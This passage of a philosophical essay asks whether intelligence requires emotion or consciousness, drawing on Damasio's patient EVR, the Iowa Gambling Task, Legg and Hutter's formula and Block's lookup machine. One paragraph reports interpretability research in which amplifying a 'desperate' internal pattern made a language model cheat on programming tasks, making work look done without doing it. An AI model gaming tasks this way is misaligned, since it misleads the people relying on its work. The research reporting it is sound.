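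In Simon's system, "impatience" is only a rule to stop after a set time, and "discouragement" is only a rule to stop after a set list of methods has failed. Simon stated that a processor of this kind can serve many goals without any special mechanism for emotion. On his account, a stopping rule is enough to keep a purely rational machine from deliberating forever, though people sometimes argue that it would need a feeling to make it stop.

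Emotion has a role in Simon's theory because some needs are urgent. If every new goal joined a queue, an animal that noticed a predator would finish its meal before fleeing. The system therefore needs a process that monitors for urgent needs during other tasks and can interrupt those tasks. He identified this interruption with emotion. Loud noises, sudden movements, thirst and anxious memories can all trigger it. The interruption may start an elaborate and sensible response, as when a trained soldier hears aircraft approaching. But if the interruptions continue, they disrupt that response too, and behaviour becomes disorganised.

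According to the theory, emotion should decline as skill grows. A beginner cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a practised one can talk while riding. Similarly, salesmen find customers less stressful once they have learned to predict them. Emotion is most useful in unfamiliar and fast-changing situations, so a person may need very little of it for familiar work that everyone would call intelligent.

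Simon said almost nothing about felt emotion. He assumed that the feelings people report come from the bodily arousal that an interruption sets off, which would mean that the feeling follows the interruption and does not cause it.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, asked in 1986 "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, dismisses the line as hype because it assumes that machines can have emotions. But Minsky had an unusual theory of emotions, describing them in a later interview as different ways of thinking, each with its own arrangement of the mind's resources. In his account, fear gives top priority to avoiding certain things and suppresses some long-range planning, which may be why people feel panic. Pain makes relief the main goal, and someone in pain finds it hard to work on a problem that takes a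 long time.

Minsky also suggested that children acquire some of their goals through pride and shame. A hungry animal that gets food by pressing a lever learns a new means to a goal it already had, but this kind of learning can't explain how a child acquires a goal that serves no earlier one. On his account, when someone a child is attached to praises the child, pride turns what the child was trying to do into a value, and when the same person scolds the child, shame makes it taboo. If he was right, people without emotion would lack many human goals. Designers can give a machine goals by other means, however, so his proposal explains how people come to care about things but doesn't show that every intelligent system must acquire its goals this way.

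### Deciding what is relevant

Anyone deciding what to do knows an enormous number of facts, nearly all of them irrelevant, and checking each one for relevance would take forever. This is one version of what philosophers call the frame problem. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa claimed in 1987 that emotions "spare us the paralysis" by controlling which features of a situation stand out (quoted in Ransom, *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*). Seager describes this proposal as nature's solution to the frame problem and connects it with the difficulty of building machines with general intelligence.

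De Sousa's article on emotion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with *Othello*. Iago draws Othello's attention to Desdemona's friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, but never proves that she is unfaithful to Othello. Once Othello is jealous, the same evidence convinces him of conclusions he would not have considered before. On this theory, emotions determine which questions a person asks, and so strongly influence the answers.

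Majeed explains in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* that de Sousa thought emotions make up for "the insufficiency of reason" by working somewhat as perception does. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines still look unequal after you measure them and find they are the same length. Some emotions resist knowledge in the same way. A nervous passenger, for example, may stay afraid after reading that flying is safe. This resistance can be useful because it limits the options a person considers. It also helps explain Othello's mistake, since his jealousy keeps his attention on the handkerchief and away from innocent explanations.

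Ransom accepts that emotions may well help you pick out the important facts and options once you know what kind of situation you are in. But Ransom argues that emotions can't help you recognise the situation in the first place, because they depend on your having recognised it. For example, a knife is useful when you are making supper and frightening when a stranger is holding it. Darwin remarked that soup in a beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor a beard is disgusting in itself. Some other process must distinguish these cases before the right emotion can arise. A rabbit may not need to recognise the context before it fears a hawk, but Ransom doubts that many things in human life are bad in every context.

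A defender of de Sousa might answer that recognising a situation and reacting to it happen together and help each other. That would preserve a modest role for emotion, but we would still need to explain the process that told the two knives apart. Ransom observed that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine, largely because of the frame problem, and asked whether emotion was what was missing. Language models have since become good at working out which facts matter in an open-ended request. If they feel nothing, felt emotion is not the only way to solve the problem.

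### Giving a damn

John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn is a separate argument, about what understanding is. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that in his view computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge them. A person who reads about a humiliation knows what is at stake because they could be humiliated too.

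*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this to language models through the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. The article presents care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions that make understanding possible. It opposes "additive" theories, on which concern could be added to a system that already understands. If the article is right, a system without concern does not understand in the first place.

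This is a constitutive claim, so no list of a model's successes could refute it. Its plausibility depends on what is being understood. Perhaps nobody can fully understand humiliation without being able to suffer it. It is much less clear that understanding why a bridge fell down requires a self that can be hurt. An engineer who cares will recheck the calculations when a measurement doesn't fit, and will withdraw a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. A machine might reliably do the same without any feeling. Haugeland could reply that the machine isn't taking responsibility for its conclusion, since nothing happens to it if the bridge falls. But then the dispute is about responsibility, and we don't usually judge an engineer's intelligence by how much they have to lose.

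### The patient EVR

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits de Sousa and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio with independently showing how important emotions are in making decisions. Damasio's evidence came from patients with brain damage. In 1985 he and Paul Eslinger described EVR, an accountant who had a large tumour removed from behind his forehead at the age of 35. He lost brain tissue on both sides, mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes.

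After the operation, EVR had an IQ of around 130, a score that only about 2% of people reach. But he went into business with a man others had warned him about, and lost his savings. He could not keep a job. His wife divorced him, and a second marriage, which his family had advised against, ended within about two years. Getting ready for work could take him two hours. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and management and driving past each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

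EVR still knew how to behave. In a 1991 study by Jeffrey Saver and Damasio, he did as well as healthy people or better at thinking of ways to handle awkward social situations, predicting what would follow and reasoning about moral dilemmas. He had difficulty when he had to choose for himself. Ransom lists several points at which emotion might contribute to a decision, from noticing that one is needed, to finding, examining and ranking the options, to acting on the result. EVR seems to have managed the middle steps and failed near the end.

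Damasio connected the failure with emotion. In a study he published with colleagues in 1990, patients with damage like EVR's looked at disturbing pictures without the slight increase in sweating that such pictures cause in most people. A sudden loud noise still made them sweat more, so they had not lost every emotional reaction. Damasio proposed that when we consider an option, the body partly re-creates its reaction to similar choices in the past. This "somatic marker" draws attention to a danger or an opportunity and rules out some options before we reason about them. Without it, EVR could describe every restaurant accurately but have no preference among them.

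### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary intelligence tests had not detected EVR's problem, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a test that would. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced one in 1994, in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*. Each player receives $2,000 in play money and tries to win as much as possible by turning over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know that in advance.

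| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain of $250 |

The researchers compared healthy volunteers, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and patients with ventromedial damage, including EVR. The healthy volunteers tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. EVR and the other ventromedial patients kept preferring A and B, which paid more immediately but cost more in the end.

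In 1997 Bechara and colleagues repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. They measured the players' sweating and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew about it. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to sweat slightly more before they reached for a bad deck, although they could not yet say anything was wrong with it. By about card 50 they all had a hunch about which decks were bad, and by card 80 seven of the ten could explain how the decks differed. The other three never could, but they still chose well. None of the six patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them eventually explained correctly which decks were bad but continued to choose badly.

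The researchers concluded that unconscious bodily signals steer people towards good decisions before they know why the decisions are good. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in their 2004 paper, *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They suspected that the original questions were too vague to bring out everything the players knew. They asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it paid, and the players' answers showed knowledge of the better strategy more reliably than their choices did. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices, so no unconscious signal was needed to explain those choices.

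The sweating has other explanations too. The bad decks, A and B, carry larger sums, and when another team changed the game in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger sums, players sweated more before choosing the good decks. The patients' failure may also have another cause. The bad decks begin with several cards without penalties, so they seem best at first and players must later change their minds. Maia and McClelland suggested that the patients found this change difficult. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea in a 2005 study by reordering the cards so that the losses appeared early. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

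Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis never required players to be ignorant of the strategy, and that some patients had known which decks were bad but could not use that knowledge. This finding remains the most striking result in their favour, but it comes from three people, and a general difficulty in abandoning habits might also explain it. EVR's troubles in daily life were real whatever the card game measures, but the experiments leave it uncertain how far a loss of emotion caused them, because the damaged tissue has other functions.

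### Whether EVR lost his intelligence

Someone who thinks intelligence is what IQ tests measure will say that EVR kept his intelligence. He reasoned, calculated and remembered better than most people, and on this view he was an intelligent man with a serious disability in making decisions. His case then counts against the claim that intelligence requires emotion, because he scored high despite having lost much of his emotional response.

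EVR had lost a good deal of his intelligence if we use the broader definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He wanted a job, a marriage and some savings, and he could no longer keep any of them. Defenders of the emotion view can say that the tests missed this loss because the examiner does some of the work. The examiner sets the problem and says when to start and stop, but in ordinary life EVR had to do all of this himself.

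That is a good criticism of IQ tests, but it supports only a limited conclusion. EVR's ability to run his life was badly damaged, but he could still do much that requires intelligence, so even on the broader definition he had lost only some of his intelligence. His case also does not show what a mind that had never had emotions would be like, because he had 35 years of normal emotional life to learn from. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Their basic intellectual abilities were normal, but unlike EVR they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. People may therefore need early emotional learning to acquire some kinds of understanding, though these two patients had not lost every emotion either.

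All of this evidence comes from human brains, which evolved to use emotional responses in making choices. When a surgeon removes part of such a brain, the rest may have no other way to do what that part did. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a system built differently would need emotion to be intelligent.

### Whether a functional emotion would do

Simon, Minsky, de Sousa and Damasio all argue from a job that emotion does, such as interrupting a task, ranking goals or making some facts stand out. A functional emotion could do any of these jobs without being felt. Rosalind Picard, whose 1997 book *Affective Computing* Ransom quotes, thought that AI researchers had neglected emotion and could potentially give it to computers. She saw the importance of emotion as a reason to build better machines rather than to conclude that machines could never be intelligent.

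The Iowa experiments do not show that feeling plays a special role. If Bechara and colleagues are right, bodily signals guided the players before the players were aware of any reason for their choices, so the signals acted as functional emotions. If Maia and McClelland are right, the players relied on knowledge they could report, which is a matter of access consciousness. Damasio believes that conscious feelings help people plan and learn, but the card game was not designed to separate the effect of a feeling from that of the accompanying bodily response.

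Minsky would have rejected the distinction between felt and functional emotion. He imagined a critic complaining that he had explained how pain affects the mind but not how it feels, and he answered that hurting consists of those changes in our thinking, along with our clumsy attempts to describe them. If that is true, a machine that went through the same changes would hurt. Someone who thinks that feeling is more than these changes has to explain what the extra element contributes to intelligence once the changes have already reordered the machine's goals.

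Defenders of this view could answer that the feeling itself changes an animal's priorities. Pain seems to stop us from walking on a broken ankle because it is unpleasant, not because of a separate signal that accompanies the unpleasantness. This may well be how pain works in people. But to show that intelligence requires felt emotion, they would have to show that nothing else could have the same effect, and a robot that stops using a damaged leg when a sensor detects strain already achieves a simple version of it.

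In Anthropic's study of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Sofroniew and colleagues, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often on programming tasks. The pattern therefore helped cause the cheating, and it changed the model's strategy, as a functional emotion should. But the result also resembles the disruption of behaviour by emotion that Simon warned about, since the model made the task look done instead of doing it.

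The experiment shows that such patterns can influence a capable system, but not that the system needs them. Fear can affect how a person plays chess without giving them the ability to play. To find out whether a model's intelligence depends on functional emotions, researchers would have to suppress the patterns and test which abilities it lost. Even a large loss would show only that the model needed states that function like emotions, not whether it had ever felt them.

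## The view that intelligence is an ability, whatever is felt

Many AI researchers and some philosophers hold the ability view, that intelligence is a capacity to reach goals or solve problems across many situations. On this view, whether a system has ever felt anything makes no difference to its intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact version of the ability view is a formula from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and expressed what those definitions had in common mathematically. They wanted to put people, dogs, flies and chatbots on one scale, so they could not assume that what they measured had language, a body or a brain.

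In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone keeps tossing two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. They consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and an agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward.

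Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight. They measure an environment's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the agent's score in it. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

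Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Simplest (weight 1/2) | Middle (weight 1/4) | Most complex (weight 1/8) | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters only the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masters only the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Fairly good at all three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

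The all-rounder scores higher without mastering anything. Deep Blue resembles the agent that scored 0.125, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. Deep Blue would easily beat this program at chess, but the program can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

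Legg and Hutter intend their measure to capture ability rather than luck. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You soon learn that "yes" wins the note, so you say it in the thirteenth round, not knowing that he will shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say "no" and live. They hold that "yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what you knew.

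They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better, on average, if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The choice of weights can change which agent scores highest. With weights of 5/8, 1/8 and 1/8 in the table, the agent that masters only the simplest environment would have scored 0.625 and beaten the all-rounder, which would still have scored 0.525.

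The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, and that this number should be small for any reasonable choice. But even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left a practical test for later. They were not sure that people would score highly, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

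No term in the formula refers to experience. The reward is a number, and an agent can pursue it whether or not receiving it is pleasant. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness and emotion matter for their purposes only if they have a measurable effect on performance. If emotion helps an agent adapt, the agent will score higher. They add that if someone proved that no feasible machine could exceed a certain score, and people did exceed it, people would have some ingredient that no computer has, "perhaps consciousness".

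Legg and Hutter therefore leave the causal claim open and reject only the constitutive one. Their reason is practical. They want to build powerful and flexible machines, and a property that doesn't affect what a machine does can't help with that. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind may need a different concept.

### Whether any intelligent activity needs consciousness

In his 1992 book *Consciousness Reconsidered*, the American philosopher Owen Flanagan named the broader claim "conscious inessentialism". This is the thesis that any intelligent activity could in principle be carried out without consciousness, even if we do it consciously. Flanagan and Polger (1995) defended it in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. They meant that consciousness is not logically or metaphysically necessary for the activity. It may still do something in people, just as the water does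 something in Block's hydraulic computer even though other computers work without it. They thought the thesis made it more pressing to explain why consciousness evolved, which they called the hardest problem in the field.

They were replying to Todd Moody, who imagined an Earth populated by zombies. Moody argued that zombies would never have come up with our ways of talking about consciousness and dreams, so at least one thing we do would require consciousness. But a machine that monitored its own processing might need words for what it detected. Even if Moody was right, his argument applies only to how people talk about the mind and would not show that engineering or mathematics requires consciousness.

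Conscious inessentialism can't establish the ability view by itself. Declan Smithies could agree that a zombie would write the same proofs and mend the same engines as we do, and still deny that it was reasoning. To conclude from the thesis that an unconscious system could be intelligent, we must also assume that whether an activity is intelligent depends only on what gets done. The ability view therefore needs a definition of intelligence that is convincing on other grounds.

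In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Kei-Sing Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more examples of it. To test a system, we choose a panel of human or automatic judges to score both the original examples and the new ones. The system is intelligent about that concept if no judge's scores for the two groups differ by more than a set tolerance. For example, ChatGPT is intelligent about the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, if the judges cannot reliably tell the pictures it produces in that style from real ones.

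Ng states that this definition does not presuppose consciousness. It doesn't require learning either, so a language model whose settings never change can still qualify. But Ng also accepts that a species shows intelligence when it produces new generations of offspring. This makes the definition too broad, because rabbits reliably reproduce without having to work anything out. The way they reproduce has nothing to do with intelligence, even though they are probably conscious.

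### The argument that machines already have general intelligence

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered that it does. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim for earlier models, comparing them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow by modern standards but already general-purpose.

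Chen and his three co-authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they require breadth, or ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like ours. To decide how much ability is enough, they look to clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however fast they calculate.

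They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at their university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

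Their argument leaves no separate role for consciousness. They call intelligence a "functional property" that different materials can support, so experience could matter only through its effects on how a system functions. They do not require agency, the capacity to form goals and act on them, either. They accept that language models do not form independent goals as people do, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They say we would call such an oracle intelligent. On their account, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

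Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this much too quick. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* supported this by arguing that nobody has set a task in an open-ended situation, so the system has to work out what is worth doing. If a user does this for it, the contributor argued, some of the intelligence belongs to the user. Similarly, the patient EVR could solve the problems examiners set him but could not run his own life.

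This is a good objection to the comparison with the oracle, but it adds another ability to the requirements for intelligence and does not mention feeling. That ability could also come in degrees. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that some models already set themselves smaller goals while working on a problem and go back to them after reaching a dead end. He thought companies keep models from setting more independent goals largely because unpredictable products would be dangerous.

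Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the argument. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that a system without a body can't do some of those things, they accuse the critics of favouring humans. In their defence, Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move but whose intelligence nobody doubted. Conner replied that Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals throughout his life. Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by leaving control of the body out of their list of cognitive tasks, but they would then have to explain why the rest of the list should follow human abilities so closely.

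The legal philosopher Brian Leiter cited as evidence a finding by legal researchers that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation is that judges sometimes rely on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions never encounters them. Another participant answered that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant newcomer who had read only the opinions would make the same mistakes.

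### Real intelligence and imitation

In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser objects to defining intelligence by cognitive tasks. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are the ones that take intelligence. He also considers it too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence could satisfy it, as fool's gold satisfies a definition of gold as "a yellowish metal". Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He says this capacity normally produces skill in mathematics and language, but immaturity or brain damage can prevent someone from showing it.

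Feser compares AI to stage magic. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller are not performing real magic, however good the illusion, because we know what sort of methods they use. He thinks we also know that computers are not really intelligent, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. On his view, improving the program would only make the illusion more convincing.

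The comparison works for magic because we can say what happened instead. The coin didn't vanish but went up the magician's sleeve. If a program seems to find a contradiction in a contract, Feser needs to say what it did instead. His answer is that the program never grasped what the contract meant. But a neuron doesn't grasp meaning either and responds only to physical and chemical signals, so this kind of argument would count against brains too. Feser could accept that, since he believes human thought involves more than the brain, but his readers would have to share that belief before accepting his conclusion about machines.

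John Searle made a related point when he said that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Agüera y Arcas (2025), a defender of machine intelligence, responds with Turing's proof that a single universal machine can carry out any computation that another computing machine can, given a description of that machine. The universal machine imitates the other one, but its results are real. A perfect imitation of intelligence would therefore be intelligent if intelligence is like calculation, but not if it is like rain. Agüera y Arcas accepts that his conclusion depends on understanding intelligence in terms of function, an understanding that Feser and Searle reject.

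*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) raises a different objection, that artificial general intelligence is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Someone who holds the ability view could accept this objection, since it concerns what machines will be able to do. But it assumes that a machine has to model such a system to match its abilities, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain.

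### New mathematics as evidence

Critics also doubt that test scores show intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks don't assess everything general intelligence demands, so rising scores cannot show that a system has met those demands. A model with a good score may also have only memorised the answers, because test questions and answers can leak into its training text. New problems are a better test, and in 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with new problems each year. Research mathematics is a harder test still, because the Olympiad's organisers already know the answers to its problems.

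The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and in early 2026 a research team reported that AI had helped to solve several of them. In its paper, which a contributor to Leiter Reports quoted at length, the team was unusually cautious about how new the solutions were. AI-assisted solutions to four other problems, numbers 1026, 397, 333 and 281 in a public list, had already turned out to repeat published work. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising that it did. The team called such problems "low-hanging fruit" and thought the right expert could easily have solved any of theirs.

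That judgement applied to those problems at that time, and few people would extend it to the harder theorems that AI systems have proved since. Both kinds of result support the ability view, because we ordinarily judge mathematicians by their proofs and don't ask about their inner lives before deciding whether the work took intelligence. A proof is correct or incorrect whatever its author felt.

But the repeated solutions also show that a correct answer is not always enough to establish intelligence. When a system produces a proof that someone published forty years ago, it may have worked the proof out or retrieved it. The proof could look identical either way, but most of us would credit it to intelligence only if the system had worked it out. If we make that distinction, it matters how a system gets its answers.

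### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block made this objection in its most extreme form in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He observed that simple tricks can fool people for a while. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words. If you mentioned your father, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A defender of the ability view can reply that the program's responses soon expose the trick, so Block asked about a machine whose responses never would.

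Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and sends the reply that comes next. It can therefore respond sensibly to anything a judge might type. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, by which he means that it does not think or reason. The intelligence we see in its replies belongs to the people who made the list.

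A list of every sensible hour-long conversation could never exist. Suppose an hour's conversation contains 20,000 characters, each chosen from 100 letters, digits and other marks. That allows 100<sup>20,000</sup>, or 10<sup>40,000</sup>, possible strings. Most are gibberish, but if just one in 10<sup>30,000</sup> were a sensible conversation, the list would still need 10<sup>10,000</sup> entries, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

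The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the lookup machine against Chen and colleagues at Daily Nous, considers its size irrelevant. He argues that if an unintelligent machine could in principle produce the right behaviour, intelligence can't be defined as producing that behaviour. That objection is correct, but size still matters to what we can infer from a real machine's behaviour. No computer could store even a tiny part of the list, so a machine that can handle almost any conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

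Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good replies without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent. The lookup machine is no reason to assume that, because language models work differently.

In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), Drew McDermott argues that the table-lookup thought experiment is fair only if the list covers every case and did not come from conscious beings acting out a response to every possible input. If people had acted out the replies, the machine would be playing back the conversations of intelligent beings. Without such people, it is hard to see how anyone could separate the sensible conversations from the rest.

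Legg and Hutter call an agent intelligent if it performs well in a huge range of environments, and they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table. Block thinks it absurd to call such a table intelligent. Ng also counts systems that rely on memorising as intelligent. This position is consistent, and perhaps sensible for an engineer, who wants the machine to work. But it means calling a machine intelligent even if all its replies were settled before the conversation began, and most people don't use the word that way.

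### What counts as the right kind of process

A defender of the ability view can avoid calling the lookup machine intelligent by adding a process condition, as Deep Blue's critics did. But it is hard to say which ways of producing intelligent behaviour should count. If only the human way does, we exclude other kinds of intelligence by definition. Block illustrates this with Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works very differently from ours. The difference might be like that between a machine that reasons directly in English and one that first translates English into a logical language. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent because of such differences. He wants to exclude some processes without insisting on a single correct one.

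A reasonable version of the condition requires the system to work out its responses from information about the situation, using methods that apply to many different cases. The lookup machine doesn't meet this condition. If someone deletes every entry asking for the sum of 17 and 26, the machine can no longer answer that question, even though it still has the entries for 17 plus 25 and 17 plus 27. Anyone who knows how to add can answer it without having seen that sum before.

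There is evidence that language models meet at least part of this condition. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predict that the same word will follow it again. This works even for invented names that were not in the training text, so the model applies a method, though a very simple one, and does not retrieve a stored answer. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites this work against critics who say that models only interpolate, or fill gaps between training examples. He adds that researchers can rarely tell where interpolation ends, because nobody can fully describe what the training text covered and because text varies in so many ways that almost any new input differs from every example in some way.

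Maudlin requires more similarity to us. He says we begin with our own case and call others intelligent when we have good reason to think they do something appropriately similar. When we buy an apple, he says, a glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if we know that people have spent years making imitation apples. Engineers have likewise built language models to produce human-like text, so Maudlin thinks such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than from a person.

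He is right that we should consider a machine's origin. But researchers can examine the inside of a model, just as a suspicious shopper can cut the apple open. If they find that the model solves a problem by a sound general method, it matters much less that engineers built it.

### Learning something new

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it needed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view that benchmarks measure only skill, which developers can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general ability to reason. If two students reach the same standard in Spanish, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, they have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently.

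Chollet's measure can rule out the lookup machine, which never learns, but only if we know something about what is inside it, because the measure counts what the system had at the start. The machine's list includes conversations in which the judge teaches a new card game and then plays it, so the machine would appear to learn the game in minutes. To see that it hadn't, we would have to know that its list already contained every possible lesson and every possible hand.

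Chen and colleagues consider the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that the gap between children and models is too large for this comparison. She thinks the gap suggests that a baby recognises a pattern where a model relies on sheer quantity.

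The chess example shows that slow learners can end up with as much skill. But if we had to choose one of the two masters to learn an unfamiliar game by next week, we would choose the one who mastered chess in a year, and we would probably call that person more intelligent. Ng treats the quality of what a system can do now and its ability to take on new tasks as separate dimensions, so a model might be extremely capable and still be a poor learner by human standards. On Chollet's account, poor learning would count against the model's intelligence whether or not it felt anything.

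### Whether the process must be conscious

By accepting the process condition, we might seem to concede the main point to those who think intelligence requires consciousness. If good performance is not enough, they can say that the missing element is experience.

Block's lookup machine does not support the view that intelligence requires feeling, because what the machine lacks is the right kind of processing. If it were conscious and felt satisfaction each time it found an entry, it would still be reading from a list, and Block's reason for denying that it thinks would still apply. If engineers replaced the list with a mechanism that worked out each reply from what the judge had said, that reason would no longer apply, even if the new machine felt nothing.

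Intelligence might still require experience as well as the right processing, but showing this would take a separate argument, such as Smithies's claim that only a conscious being can have beliefs. Maudlin's version of the condition leaves more room for such a requirement, because conscious thought might be one of the ways a machine has to resemble us. Maudlin doesn't say that it is, though, and he admits that we don't yet understand how we produce intelligent behaviour ourselves. To decide which resemblances count, we would already need to know whether intelligence requires consciousness.

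Block treats whether a system thinks and whether it is conscious as separate questions. Schwitzgebel lists him among the theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all, but Block was willing to say that the android Data thinks without knowing whether Data is conscious. His requirement that intelligence come from the right kind of internal process therefore does not depend on experience.

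Agüera y Arcas connects processing and consciousness more closely. He points out that nobody talks about "fruit zombies" that pick fruit selectively without recognising it, because picking fruit selectively is how we tell that something recognises it. He thinks similar reasoning applies to consciousness. In his view, social animals had to model one another, which led them to model themselves, and self-consciousness is awareness of one's own awareness. If he is right, a machine that did all of this would be conscious, and some kinds of social intelligence might be impossible without consciousness. But consciousness would come with the processing, so nobody would have to check for it separately before calling the machine intelligent.

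## What consciousness contributes to intelligent behaviour in people and animals

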